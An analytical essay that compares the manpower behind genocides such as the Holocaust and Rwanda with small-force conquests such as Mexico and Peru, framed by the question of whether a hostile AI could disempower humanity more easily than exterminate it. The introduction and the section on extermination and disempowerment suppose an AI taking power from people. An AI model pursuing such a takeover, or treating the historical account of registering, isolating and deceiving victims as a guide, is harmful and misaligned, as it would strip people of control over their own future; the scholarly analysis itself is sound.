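# What genocides and small-force conquests required, and what the contrast suggests for AI

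## What is compared, and how it is measured

Genocide is the deliberate destruction of a people, and conquest is the seizure of power over one. Historically, the two seem to have needed very different amounts of manpower. The Nazi murder of Europe's Jews drew on police forces, railways and ministries across a continent. Straus (2004) estimates in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?* that around 200,000 people joined attacks on civilians in Rwanda in 1994. By contrast, a few hundred Spaniards brought down the Aztec state in Mexico between 1519 and 1521, and a smaller band seized the Inca emperor in Peru in 1532, both with a great deal of local help. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) infer from this contrast that a hostile AI system would find it far easier to take power from humanity than to kill everyone. Does the record show that overthrowing a society takes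 far fewer people and resources than killing its members, and if so, does the pattern carry over to AI?

### Genocide and deprivation

Raphael Lemkin, a lawyer from a Polish Jewish family who had fled to the United States, coined the word genocide during the Second World War from the Greek for race or tribe and the Latin for killing. *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (Lemkin, 1944) defines it more broadly than massacre, as "a coordinated plan of different actions" to destroy the foundations of a national group's life and, in the end, the group. Lemkin traced the German plan through eight fields, including local government, schooling, property and food. Some of the methods, such as restricting food, involved no shooting. By his wartime figures, Germans were getting 93 per cent of their pre-war diet, Poles in Warsaw 66 per cent and Jews 20 per cent.

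Such a wide definition makes it hard to compare genocide with conquest. Lemkin listed the abolition of self-government and of local courts among the techniques of genocide, and by that standard many conquests were genocides too. The legal definition is narrower. Moses, in *The Holocaust, Genocide and the Origins of the Commensurability Problem*, argues that the drafters of 1948 redefined genocide so that it resembled the Holocaust more closely.

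The result was the United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (adopted in 1948, reissued in 2023). Article II lists five acts: killing members of a group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing destructive living conditions on them, preventing births, and forcibly transferring their children to another group. Any of these acts is genocide if the perpetrators intend to destroy, "in whole or in part", a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such". The definition does not cover political groups. Many scholars use the term more widely than the Convention does, applying it to Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, where most of the dead came from the same ethnic group as their killers.

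The clause on conditions of life covers deprivation, which means killing people by denying them food, water, shelter or medical care, often through expulsion or forced labour. The Convention never names starvation, as Weisz (2022) complains in *Starvation Genocide and the Triumph of Raphael Lemkin*, but the clause covers it when somebody has "calculated" the conditions to destroy the group. It does not cover a famine caused by blunders or indifference.

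The words "in part" can apply broadly. On 19 November 2026, the UN's highest court ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) notes that the court had never before found a state responsible for committing the crime. The majority inferred an intent to destroy a substantial part of the group. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, it accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 dead, while more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A campaign can therefore be genocide in law even if most of its targets survive, and such a campaign requires much less of its organisers than killing a whole people.

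The six dissenting judges thought that either forced displacement or collective punishment could explain what the army did. The court answered that genocidal intent can coexist with other aims, according to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026). Deprivation seems to have been the hardest charge to prove. The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) considered four kinds of act. The court found killing, serious harm and the prevention of births, so by elimination the charge it did not find proven was deprivation, or "conditions of life".

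### Extermination and disempowerment

Extermination means killing every member of a group or, in the AI debate, every human. Few genocides have come near it. Disempowerment is the lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, whether or not people survive.

Exterminating humanity would also disempower it, so disempowerment cannot be harder than extermination. That follows without historical evidence, but history might show how much harder extermination is, and why.

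The closest historical parallel to disempowerment is small-force conquest, in which a tiny outside force overthrows a state with a far larger population. The parallel is imperfect, because conquerors had strong reasons to keep their subjects alive. They lived off their subjects' tribute and labour, and many governed through existing local rulers and officials (indirect rule). Conquerors could also lose power, and a victory that the losers reverse within a few years is not a model for a lasting loss of control.

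### Six measures

The first measure is the number of participants, meaning everyone who contributed to the undertaking, including clerks, railwaymen, guards and looters. Perpetrators are a narrower group, which Straus defines as people who took part in an attack meant to kill or seriously injure a civilian. The definition includes members of an attacking group who struck nobody themselves, but excludes people who only looted or who walked a night patrol that attacked no one.

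The same strictness must apply to the conquests. "A few hundred Spaniards" counts only the outsiders and omits the local allies, the people of the conquered region who fought for, supplied or governed for the conqueror. Comparing that figure with a count of every Rwandan who joined an attack compares the core of one undertaking with the whole of another. The share of the work done by local people is therefore a separate measure, and it matters for genocides as well. Lemkin described how the German occupiers relied on ethnic Germans already living in the conquered countries, and how they gave political privileges to local Nazi parties in Norway and the Netherlands.

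The killing rate is the number of people killed per day over a stated period. It depends heavily on which period one picks and on how many people the killers could reach. Tammes (2022), in *An Epidemiological Perspective on the Investigation of Genocide*, takes up a dispute over whether the Holocaust or the Rwandan genocide was the more intense. An earlier study by Stone had put the Holocaust at 14,700 deaths a day over its worst 100 days, in 1942, and Rwanda at 8,000 a day. Tammes divided the deaths by the time that members of each group had spent alive and in danger, counted in person-months (one person alive for one month), and the order reversed:

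| | Deaths per 1,000 person-months |
|---|---|
| Rwanda, spring 1994 | 396 |
| Holocaust, August–October 1942 | 223 |
| Holocaust, March 1942–November 1944 | 85 |

Both rankings are valid because they measure different things. The daily rate measures how fast the killers' organisation could kill, and the mortality rate measures the danger to a member of the group. Tammes's figures have flaws that bias the comparison in opposite directions. The Holocaust data cover only Jews who died, and leaving out survivors raises that rate. The Rwandan rate rests on the assumption that 86 per cent of the Tutsi died, which is higher than several other estimates.

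Duration depends on which events are taken as the start and end. Straus dates the genocide in Rwanda from 6 April to 19 July 1994, whereas Rwandan law covers crimes from October 1990 to the end of 1994. The duration of a conquest is even harder to define. The Spaniards captured the Inca emperor in a single day in 1532, but Inca resistance lasted until 1572.

Dependence on a state means how far the undertaking needed registers, police, transport and a chain of command. Genocide under the Convention does not require a state, since Article IV provides for the punishment of private individuals as well as rulers and officials. Outsiders can badly misjudge this dependence while events are going on. Early commentators on Rwanda wrote that the state had collapsed, but specialists later showed, as Straus recounts, that it had organised the killing. For conquests, the conquered state also matters,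 because an invader who captures a working administration can use it.

The last point of comparison is how the victims could respond. Tammes followed some 117,000 Jews in the Netherlands, of whom about 28 per cent survived. Some lived through the camps, while others hid, fled, gained exemption from deportation or had their official status as Jews changed. People facing conquest usually had more choices. They could fight, withhold food, bargain, or join the invader against a rival, though a group that someone has decided to destroy can seldom make such an alliance.

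### How a count changes with its definition

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 people die in one district over 50 days. Guards hold the victims in a camp, and a small squad shoots them at a site nearby while other guards surround it to stop escapes. Clerks list the victims, drivers bring them in, and neighbours empty the victims' houses afterwards.

| Who is added to the count | Number added | Running total | Victims per person counted |
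|---|---|---|---|
| People who killed | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| Guards around the killing site | 300 | 500 | 20 |
| Guards who only kept the camp closed | 500 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Clerks and drivers | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5 |
| Looters who joined no attack | 3,000 | 5,000 | 2 |

Straus's definition covers the first two rows and gives 500 perpetrators, while a count of all participants covers every row and gives 5,000. The killing rate is 200 a day whichever count is used. A writer can correctly quote 50 victims per person to argue that mass killing needs few people, or two per person to argue that it needs many.

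Now suppose that half of the victims died of hunger in the camp before the squad reached them. The guards who only kept the gates shut and whoever cut the rations then did much of the killing, but a definition based on attacks leaves them out. The number of participants is therefore the better measure for genocides by deprivation.

Estimates for real cases vary at least as widely. In Rwanda, if two or three attackers joined in killing each victim, there were two to three million perpetrators. If 500,000 people died and each perpetrator killed ten, there were 50,000. Straus sets out both calculations and found both patterns: neighbours who attacked once, close to home, and soldiers and militiamen who moved from place to place. Human Rights Watch's *Numbers* likewise rejects any simple formula for estimating the number of killers from the number of victims. For a long time, Holocaust scholars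 did not ask how many perpetrators there were. PBS's *Worse Than War*, an extract from Daniel Goldhagen's book, criticises the central works for not even raising the question.

### Why death tolls and army sizes are uncertain

Freiberger (2012) points out in *Counting deaths* that many deaths in war go unrecorded and every side has an interest in distorting the figures. As a result, estimates for single sites in Rwanda often differ tenfold. At the Murambi technical school, a government commission put the dead at some 20,000 and others later said 70,000, but only around 5,000 bodies had been exhumed by 1996, according to Human Rights Watch.

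Researchers therefore often subtract the survivors from the number of Tutsi alive beforehand, but both numbers are in doubt. Human Rights Watch subtracted 150,000 survivors from 657,000 Tutsi, which gives 507,000 dead. Verpoorten (2014), in *Rwanda*, began with about 812,000 Tutsi, which gives 662,000 dead if 150,000 survived and 512,000 if 300,000 did. The closeness of 507,000 and 512,000 is weak confirmation of either figure, because the second assumes about 155,000 more Tutsi and 150,000 more survivors, and these differences nearly cancel.

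The starting population is uncertain partly because people had reason to hide their ethnicity. McDoom (2020), in *Contested Counting*, compared the 1991 national census with local registers in one prefecture, Ruhengeri, where officials knew the families, and found that the census had understated the Tutsi by about 14 per cent. It had also understated the Twa, a small and marginalised group whom the government had less motive to conceal. This points more to people passing as Hutu to census-takers than to the central government falsifying the count, though McDoom does not regard the matter as settled. He estimates that 491,000 to 522,000 Tutsi were killed, while the Rwandan government's figure is 1,074,017 dead, about 94 per cent of them Tutsi. He also warns against averaging rival estimates, because the most exaggerated ones would distort the average most.

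Army sizes in the age of conquest are even less certain. The victors wrote much of the record, often while seeking rewards from the Crown, and had good reason to exaggerate the enemy's numbers and understate their allies' role. Outsiders who received pay or a share of the plunder tend to appear on lists, but porters and allied warriors mostly do not. The argument about small forces therefore relies on the best documented number, the count of outsiders, while the count of porters and allies, which might undermine it, is the worst documented.

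### Why the target is usually part of a society

In most genocides, the killers targeted one group within a society and left the rest alive. The 1991 census put the Tutsi at 8.4 per cent of Rwanda's population, and even after correcting for undercounting they were a small minority. The attackers, the officials and the people who took the land and goods came from the majority. A regime that tried to kill everyone under its rule would be killing its own workforce and helpers.

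Even the Nazi occupiers, who controlled much of Europe, sorted people by usefulness as well as ancestry. Lemkin recorded that they meant to destroy the Jews completely and to absorb the Dutch and Norwegians. In Poland they deported much of the intelligentsia and clergy for forced labour and killed many intellectuals, but they intended to keep the workers and peasants.

This makes the historical comparison uneven, and more accurate counts will not fix that. The conquests subjected entire societies, while the genocides mostly killed minorities with the help or acquiescence of the people around them. Outsiders have sometimes wiped out a small, isolated people without such help, but there is no record of what it takes to kill everyone in a large society, including the people who would otherwise have done the killing.

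## The Holocaust: finding, isolating and deporting the victims

Nazi Germany and its allies and collaborators murdered about six million Jews. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *How Many People did the Nazis Murder?*, the killers shot about two million of them in more than 1,500 towns and villages of eastern Europe. About 2.7 million died in five killing centres in occupied Poland, and most of them had to be transported there. The victims were scattered among much larger populations, so the organisers had to establish who was Jewish and where each person lived, and then move whole families without provoking a fight or a mass escape. Finding and moving the victims involved people from far more occupations than killing them did.

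### Hilberg's sequence

In *The Destruction of the European Jews* (1961), the political scientist Raul Hilberg reconstructed this process from the Germans' own files. He divided it into stages, which the historian Christopher Browning lists as definition, expropriation, concentration and annihilation. Victims who did not die near home were deported between the last two stages. Hilberg held that the officials had no master plan. According to Browning's *The Revised Hilberg*, he argued that any bureaucracy set on doing a group the greatest possible harm would go through the same steps in the same order.

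| Stage | Main measures | Who carried them out |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Sorting people by their grandparents' religion | Ministry lawyers, registrars, census staff |
| Expropriation | Dismissals, forced sale of firms, special taxes, blocked accounts | Employers, tax officials, bankers, buyers |
| Concentration | Curfews, travel bans, ghettos, ration limits | City administrators, food offices, police |
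| Deportation | Arrest, guarding, transport | Secret police, local police, railway staff |

All of these people took part, though few were perpetrators in Straus's sense. Most did work similar to their usual jobs. Hilberg described the staff as a cross-section of German society, drawn from the civil service, the army, industry and the Nazi Party.

In occupied Poland the third stage began within weeks of the German victory in 1939. Hilberg gives the decrees for the Generalgouvernement, the part of the country that Germany ruled without annexing it. In November the authorities ordered Jews to wear an armband with a star. In December they banned Jews from moving to another town or going out at night, and in January from using the railways. They also ordered every Jewish community to form a council, with 12 members in smaller communities and 24 in larger ones. The councils had to hand out rations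 and recruit forced labourers.

This arrangement saved German manpower. The authorities recorded the relatives each camp labourer left behind, who served as hostages. In Łódź, they chose mainly heads of families for work outside the ghetto. A small guard of ethnic German auxiliaries, hired watchmen and Polish foremen was therefore enough, which freed police for use elsewhere. Hilberg concluded that the councils had given the Germans extra leverage even when their members were honest and tried to protect people. Many critics took this as accusing the victims. Browning notes that Hilberg softened his language in the 1985 edition but kept the claim.

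### The disarming of 1938

Before the war, the regime had also disarmed Germany's own Jews. A law of March 1938 barred Jews from making or selling firearms. On 11 November, just after the Kristallnacht pogrom, a regulation forbade them to own guns, ammunition, clubs or blades. Berlin police reported collecting about 1,700 firearms.

American lawyers have argued over whether this mattered. Stephen Halbrook, in *Nazi Firearms Law and the Disarming of the German Jews* (2000), stresses that the police could use gun records inherited from the democratic Weimar Republic, and he thinks disarmament helped leave Jews unable to resist. Bernard Harcourt replied in *On Gun Registration, the NRA, Adolf Hitler, and Nazi Gun Laws* (2004) that the March law loosened the rules for most Germans, for instance by ending the permit requirement for buying rifles and shotguns. In his view, the Nazis disarmed Jews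 as part of persecuting them, and we can learn little from this about gun control in general.

The two agree that the regime disarmed Jews on purpose. They disagree about what private weapons could have done, and the numbers support Harcourt. Jews made up less than 1 per cent of Germany's population in 1933, and fewer than 200,000 of the six million Jews killed were German. Most of the victims lived in countries whose armies Germany had defeated or driven back. In Warsaw, several hundred poorly armed fighters rose in April 1943 and held out for about four weeks. This was a real setback for the Germans, but they still destroyed the ghetto. Hilberg thought armed resistance made no difference to the outcome. That may be too sweeping, since a delay could let some people escape, but weapons could only have delayed the Germans, and few people had anywhere to go.

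### What the registers did

Seltzer and Anderson (2001), in *The Dark Side of Numbers*, examine how governments have used population statistics against vulnerable groups. They distinguish three kinds of data. National or regional totals help with planning and propaganda but are of little use in the field. A raiding party can use counts for a village or city block to estimate how many people to expect. Police can use records with names and addresses to go directly to the homes of the people they are looking for.

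The Netherlands had unusually good population records. In the 1930s H. W. Methorst, the head of the Dutch statistics bureau, promoted a register that would follow every resident "from cradle to grave" for use in municipal administration and social research. By early 1941 J. L. Lentz, his successor at the population registration office, had adapted the system to produce special registers of Jews and Roma.

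*Surviving the Holocaust* (Tammes, 2017) describes how registration worked in Amsterdam. In January 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. Residents collected a form in alphabetical order in February and returned it by early April. Clerks checked the answers against the city's existing files and marked the cards of Jewish residents with a "J" and a metal clip. From January 1942 Jews' identity cards also carried a large black "J". Historians believe nearly everyone complied. Dutch municipalities had always recorded religion, so a refusal would have been easy to spot, and in early 1941 hardly anybody could foresee what the list would be used for.

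Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews. Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that refugees avoided registering, but Tammes's data suggest that this is not the full explanation. He traced some 77,000 people who were all on the Amsterdam list, and the foreign-born among them still survived more often. With other traits held equal, he estimates a survival chance of 34 per cent for someone born abroad and 24 per cent for someone born in the Netherlands. People who had already fled the Nazis once may have been more willing to hide. German Jews also had contacts on the Jewish Council, which could grant temporary exemptions from deportation. These findings don't show that registration was harmless, because a study of registered people cannot show how they would have fared if they had not registered.

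The Germans also carried out mass murder without a register of this quality. In Kiev in September 1941, ten days after taking the city, they put up posters ordering Jews to assemble and shot those who came. A good register mattered most in western Europe, where the Germans had few men and wanted to remove Jews while everyone else went on working.

Statisticians elsewhere offered similar help. Seltzer and Anderson report that the heads of the statistical agencies in France and Norway proposed large new data-gathering schemes under German occupation or influence, and that career advantage and professional zeal seem to have motivated such men more than ideology did. René Carmille, who ran the French service, complicates this account because he also worked for the Resistance and died in Dachau. Later writers credit him with sabotaging the punch cards that would have identified Jews. Harkness,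 a writer on data, describes an early computer expert who saved lives this way. The expertise that enabled such people to do great damage also made it easier for them to sabotage the systems unnoticed.

### The trains

Yad Vashem's *Deportation of the Jews during the Holocaust* estimates that more than half of all victims were deported to their deaths. That is more than the 2.7 million who died in the killing centres, probably because trains also took people to ghettos, concentration camps and shooting sites. The German state railway, the Reichsbahn, ran the deportation system with the national railways of occupied and allied countries. The orders came from Adolf Eichmann's department in the Reich Security Main Office, the SS's police and intelligence headquarters.

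The railway treated the deportees as passengers on a group booking. According to an interview in Facing History & Ourselves' *The "Special Trains"*, Eichmann's office paid a one-way fare for each person, with children under ten at half price and those under four free, and a return fare for the guards. The Jewish Press reports that the railway charged half the third-class rate for transports of at least 400 people. *Raul Hilberg on Death Trains* explains that the timetable orders had a very low security grade, "only for internal use". One such order sent a train of 50 freight cars and two passenger cars from the Polish town of Sędziszów towards Treblinka on 30 September 1942. Stricter secrecy would have been hard to combine with routine operations, because dispatchers and station staff along the line needed to know when a train was due.

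The demand on the railways was fairly small. Tammes counts 103 trains from Westerbork, the Dutch transit camp, between July 1942 and September 1944. About two a week left for Auschwitz in the second half of 1942 and about one a week in early 1943. Even so, Tammes later found that by September 1943 only 43 per cent of Jewish men and 36 per cent of Jewish women from the Netherlands were still alive. Filling the trains was harder, since somebody had to find, arrest and guard the people on each one.

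### Why officials did more than obey

Defendants at Nuremberg, and later in Jerusalem and Frankfurt, claimed to have been "cogs in a machine" who carried out their superiors' orders. Wintrobe, in *The simple economics of criminal bureaucratic responsibility* (1998), observes that judges and prosecutors struggled with this defence because they accepted the same theory of bureaucracy, in which superiors give orders and subordinates obey.

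The economists Albert Breton and Ronald Wintrobe had already proposed a different theory in *The Bureaucracy of Murder Revisited* (1986), which describes the Nazi state as a set of competing offices whose leaders gave vague instructions and left their responsibilities overlapping. Subordinates competed to supply what the leaders seemed to want. Mixon, Sawyer and Treviño (2004), in *The bureaucracy of murder*, describe them as trading "informal services", such as initiative and new methods, for "informal payments", such as promotion. On this account Eichmann was an entrepreneur, and his defence that he was only obeying orders fails factually as well as legally.

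Some of the paperwork, including Lentz's register, went beyond compliance. Yaacov Lozowick, in a study of Eichmann's staff published by Yad Vashem, found that junior officials drafted important measures that their superiors then signed, including the rule that made Jews in Germany wear the yellow star. Mixon and his colleagues found that the most inventive subordinates received large rewards. However, they call part of their evidence anecdotal, and a promotion could equally have rewarded loyalty or experience.

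Hilberg used much of the same material but saw cooperation. In his account, the party, civil service, industry and army became so closely aligned that they fused into one machine, and by the later stages officials understood one another so well that they hardly needed orders. A quarrel in the autumn of 1941 partly supports both readings. When Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, decided to send 20,000 Jews and 5,000 Roma to the overcrowded ghetto in Łódź, the regional governor, Friedrich Uebelhoer, objected. His staff warned of epidemics and lost war production. He accused Eichmann of underhanded tactics and proposed sending the transports to Warsaw instead. Himmler told him that he had taken the wrong tone, and by 4 November twenty trains had brought the 20,000 Jews to Łódź.

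The rival offices were fighting over who would have to take the deportees, and Uebelhoer's protest contained no objection to deporting them. A regime can run a large undertaking this way with little supervision and despite a good deal of infighting, but it needs thousands of trained people who want to advance their careers and see nothing in the task that would stop them.

### Four countries compared

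In western Europe, Germany relied heavily on officials of the occupied countries, and the results varied widely. The rates for the first three countries below come from Tammes. The Danish figure is about 120 deaths in a community of some 7,500.

| | Share of Jews killed | Government during most of the occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 73% | German civilian commissioner, Dutch civil servants |
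| Belgium | 40% | German military administration, Belgian civil servants |
| France | 25% | German military administration, French government at Vichy |
| Denmark | under 2% | Danish government until August 1943 |

Local antisemitism explains little of this pattern, since it was a stronger political force in France than in the Netherlands. Geography explains more. France is large, with mountains and borders with Spain and Switzerland, and German troops occupied only part of it until November 1942. The Netherlands is flat and crowded and has no neutral neighbour. Denmark is only a few kilometres by sea from neutral Sweden. But Belgium is also flat and crowded, and its rate was little more than half the Dutch one. Norway has a very long land border with Sweden, yet it lost more than a third of its Jews after Norwegian police helped to arrest them.

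In *Accounting for Genocide* (1979), the sociologist Helen Fein compared death rates across occupied and allied Europe. She attributed the differences mainly to how tightly the Germans, especially the SS, controlled a country and to whether its own authorities cooperated, which depended partly on the strength of prewar antisemitic movements. The Dutch case fits her point about German control well. The queen and cabinet had left for London in 1940, and an able civil service kept working under a commissioner who was a committed Nazi.

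In *Hegemony and the Holocaust* (2017), the political scientist Ethan Hollander argues that governments which collaborated with Germany often saved more of their Jews than countries under direct German rule, because they kept some power and had something to bargain with. Denmark supplied food and stayed quiet, and Germany left Danish Jews alone for three years. Some collaborating governments protected some Jews and gave up others. The Vichy government protected French citizens to some extent while its police rounded up foreign Jews for deportation, and historians still disagree about how much of that was Vichy's own initiative. Bulgaria kept the Jews of its pre-war territory but handed over more than 11,000 from lands it had occupied.

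Fein and Hollander can be reconciled. A government that keeps some independence can refuse or delay a policy, but it can also volunteer to carry it out. Civil servants who stay in their jobs after losing their government are in the worst position, because they can still carry out a policy but have no government to refuse it for them.

Comparing cities within one country is a stricter test, because the occupation regime was the same throughout. In Belgium, the mayors of the Brussels area refused to hand out yellow stars in 1942, while the police in Antwerp helped with round-ups. Antwerp lost about two thirds of its Jews and Brussels well under half. Peter Tammes notes that most of Antwerp's Jews lived in one district beside the central station, which made them easier to find, so the mayors' refusal does not account for the whole gap. In the Netherlands, Marnix Croes and Tammes recovered the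 original lists of Jewish residents from about 100 municipalities. Amsterdam's survival rate was about 25 per cent, and many other Dutch cities had higher rates under the same registration order, so neither national conditions nor the register can fully explain the differences in survival.

### Who got away

About three quarters of the Jews who survived in the Netherlands did so by avoiding deportation. A Dutch Red Cross study, which Tammes summarises, found that some 16,000 survivors were never deported because they had hidden or held exemptions. About 5,500 came back from deportation. The memorial book for those who were deported and have no grave lists more than 101,000 names, so roughly one in twenty deportees survived. Once the police had put someone on a train, little could still disrupt the organisers' plan.

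The chances of avoiding deportation depended heavily on whom a person knew. Tammes compared people who differed in only one respect, starting from a group with a 24 per cent chance of survival. Marriage to a non-Jew raised the figure to 63 per cent, partly because it brought an exemption from deportation. Conversion to Christianity raised it to 66 per cent, and leaving Judaism without converting to 49 per cent, which probably reflects friends and relatives outside the Jewish community who could offer a hiding place. Senior managers and professionals had a 37 per cent chance, and unskilled workers 13 per cent. Married people and their children were less likely to survive than single adults, because hiding a whole family together was hard and many families would not separate.

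Open protest achieved less than hiding did. In February 1941, German police seized about 400 young Jewish men in a raid, and Amsterdam's workers went on strike in protest. The Germans broke the strike within days and sent the men to concentration camps. The registration forms went out that month, and residents returned them on schedule.

Most Jews in Denmark escaped because several obstacles to escape were removed at once. Georg Duckwitz, a German diplomat in Copenhagen, leaked the date of the round-up planned for the start of October 1943. Danish police did not help with the arrests, neighbours and hospitals hid people, and fishermen took about 7,200 Jews across to Sweden, which had announced that it would accept them. The German police caught fewer than 500. By the time of the warning, Denmark had been occupied for more than three years, Germany was visibly losing the war, and Danes knew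 much better what deportation could mean than the Dutch had in 1941.

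## The Holocaust: how many people killed, and how fast

Historians now estimate that 200,000 to 250,000 Germans, Austrians and ethnic Germans took part in murdering Jews. Bajohr's *Neuere Täterforschung* (2013), a survey of research on the perpetrators, attributes this range to the historian Dieter Pohl. The survey mentions only Germans and Austrians, while a Worldcrunch article about Bajohr's work includes ethnic Germans in the same range.

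For decades after the war, German courts and the public imagined a much smaller group of perpetrators. One court found that Otto Bradfisch, who was directly responsible for the shooting of 15,000 Jews and Soviet prisoners of war, had lacked a perpetrator's will, and convicted him only as an accessory to murder.

### Who is counted

*The Holocaust and German History*, from the European Holocaust research network EHRI, estimates that about 200,000 perpetrators came from the Reich, 97 or 98 per cent of them men. It counts everyone who took part in murder, directly or indirectly, and had some freedom to decide how to act. This includes people who organised deportations, shootings, camps or ghettos, guarded the victims, or killed. The figure is approximate because it is based on the strength of the organisations involved.

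This definition is wider than Straus's because it counts an official who arranged a deportation from his desk, even if he never joined an attack. It probably still excludes most typists and looters.

Within the 200,000, EHRI identifies a core of several thousand, perhaps as many as 10,000, who drove the killing. Many worked in the secret police, the SS leadership or the "Jewish desks" of various administrations. Others worked in offices that had no assigned part in the murders, and got those offices involved anyway.

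Nobody has a comparable total for foreigners. EHRI writes of hundreds of thousands of collaborators who joined in German crimes. If 200,000 of them met the same definition, the number of perpetrators would reach at least 400,000. The larger figure of more than two million auxiliaries across occupied Europe includes everyone the Germans employed, mainly as local police, regardless of what they did. In the Reichskommissariat Ukraine, the part of Ukraine under German civilian rule, the historian Ivan Dereiko counted about 80,000 police auxiliaries, which EHRI says was four times the number of German policemen there.

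These local police registered Jews, guarded ghettos, took part in round-ups and stood guard at mass shootings. Some also shot people. Only a minority seem to have been fervent antisemites. Most had been policemen before the Germans came, although in the occupied Soviet lands the Germans first recruited among captured soldiers. The Romanian government went further and ran its own programme of mass murder until August 1942, when it stopped despite German pressure.

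### The shootings

The best-known shooting units were the Einsatzgruppen, four SS and police task forces with about 3,000 men in total, which followed the German army into the Soviet Union in June 1941. They were few compared with the two million Jews shot in eastern Europe, but they had a great deal of help. In Kiev in September 1941, men from two police battalions helped one detachment kill 33,771 Jews in two days, by the detachment's own count.

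The Order Police, Germany's regular uniformed police, had about 310,000 members in 1942. The Deutsches Historisches Museum's *Many Executors and Few Deniers* reports that tens of thousands of them served in more than 100 battalions in occupied territory. Bajohr notes that they supplied most of the men in the police battalions and mobile killing units in the east. Army units also carried out massacres, and the army's Secret Field Police alone shot tens of thousands of "suspects".

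Christopher Browning studied one of these battalions in *Ordinary Men* (1992). Reserve Police Battalion 101 had just under 500 men, many of them middle-aged reservists from Hamburg. By Browning's count, it took part in shooting at least 38,000 Jews in occupied Poland and put about 45,000 more on trains to the Treblinka killing centre. The 500 men could not have done all of this alone, and most of the 38,000 died in a single operation with several other units in November 1943.

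Before the battalion's first massacre, in July 1942, its commander offered to excuse men who did not feel up to the task. Only about a dozen accepted at once. Browning attributed this largely to group pressure. As Bajohr summarises it, anyone who stepped out risked being accused of leaving the "dirty work" to his comrades, and killing soon became easier with habit. Daniel Goldhagen examined the same battalion and argued that a murderous antisemitism, widespread in German society, had motivated the men. Bajohr thinks that group pressure explains nothing without its historical setting, and that indoctrination was a necessary condition for the killing but did not trigger it. Both Browning and Goldhagen, however, describe ordinary recruits. The regime did not have to find unusual people, and fear of punishment does not explain why the men obeyed.

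Some of the shooters complained about killing women and children, and the number of witnesses made secrecy difficult. PHDN, a website that rebuts Holocaust denial, gives both as reasons for the move to killing centres. Saving labour was not an obvious reason. An essay for History News Network argues that taking people hundreds of miles to a camp was much less efficient than killing them where they lived, and that the Germans would have killed about as many people without gas. The scale of the shootings makes the second claim plausible for eastern Europe, but it is harder to believe of the Netherlands or France, where the Germans had so few men.

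### Three camps with small staffs

Operation Reinhard was the German plan to murder the Jews of the Generalgouvernement, about two million people. It used three killing centres, Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka. According to the historian Yitzhak Arad, writing for EHRI, each camp usually had 20 to 35 Germans in command, 90 to 130 guards and 700 to 1,000 Jewish prisoners forced to work there. The guards came from a training camp at Trawniki, and most were Ukrainians whom the SS had recruited from among Soviet prisoners of war. Arad's earlier article *Operation Reinhard* gives slightly lower figures of 20 to 30 SS men, 60 to 120 guards and 600 to 1,000 prisoners.

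These staffs murdered about 1.5 million Jews at the three camps. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Operation Reinhard (Einsatz Reinhard)* gives death tolls of about 925,000 at Treblinka, at least 434,508 at Belzec and at least 167,000 at Sobibor. Holocaust Denial on Trial gives about 800,000 for Treblinka and reports that the head of the operation, the SS general Odilo Globocnik, had ordered his staff to destroy most of the records.

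Several things kept the staffs small. The SS forced some of the victims to do nearly all the physical work, and regularly killed and replaced them. Most of the German staff, including every commandant, had already worked in the "euthanasia" programme, in which the regime murdered disabled people. The camps were compact and easy to watch, and they got their supplies nearby. Above all, the SS deceived the people who arrived. Most believed they had reached a labour or transit camp, and the staff hurried them so they had no time to work out the truth.

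The deception became less effective as survivors and rumours reached the ghettos. Arad describes tens of thousands of people hiding or fleeing to the forests, and thousands jumping from trains. Most of them died, but the Germans needed more men and more violence to clear the remaining ghettos. Prisoners who knew what was happening organised revolts at Treblinka in August 1943 and at Sobibor that October. Hundreds escaped, and more than a hundred of them survived. A small number of guards could therefore control a camp as long as the people inside were unable to organise.

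### Who emptied the ghettos and ran the trains

Globocnik reported to Berlin in October 1943 that 434 men had worked on the operation. That figure can only cover the operation's own personnel, because the operation depended on many other organisations. The table draws on accounts by Arad, the museum in Washington and EHRI.

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Timing deportations to match the camps' capacity | A team on Globocnik's staff under Hermann Höfle |
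| Directing each ghetto clearance | Regional SS and police commanders, with civilian officials |
| Surrounding and emptying the ghettos | German police, local police, units from Trawniki |
| Moving the victims | German state railway, with police escorts |
| Finding those who hid or fled | German and Polish police, local informers |

In Warsaw the Germans also forced the Jewish ghetto police to round people up. The 45,000 people Battalion 101 put on trains are counted in Treblinka's death toll, although none of the battalion's men belonged to the camp's staff. Some country people caught Jews who had fled, for a reward or out of fear of the Germans, and others robbed and killed them. All these groups reduced the number of guards the camps needed, because the victims arrived disarmed, exhausted and under escort.

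### Stone's hundred days

Historians knew that most of these murders happened in 1942, but few had tried to measure the daily rate. The mathematical biologist Lewi Stone did so in *Quantifying the Holocaust* (2019). He explains in The Conversation that he used a list of trains Arad published in 1987, which gave the date, number of people and destination for about 480 deportations from 393 Polish towns and ghettos. Almost everyone who reached the three camps was killed within hours, so daily arrivals closely approximate daily deaths.

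Stone then searched for the longest stretch of extreme killing and settled on the 100 days from 27 July to 4 November 1942. Live Science's *1.32 Million Jews Were Killed in Just Three Months During the Holocaust* breaks down his estimate:

| Place or method, 27 July to 4 November 1942 | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka | about 1.07 million |
| Shootings | about 301,000 |
| Auschwitz | about 91,000 |
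| Total | about 1.47 million |

The Wire gives the more precise figure for the three camps. The total is about a quarter of all the Jews murdered in the Holocaust and works out to 14,700 a day, the rate that Tammes later re-examined. The 1.32 million in some reports covers only August to October. Even in these months, when the camps were most active, about a fifth of the victims were shot.

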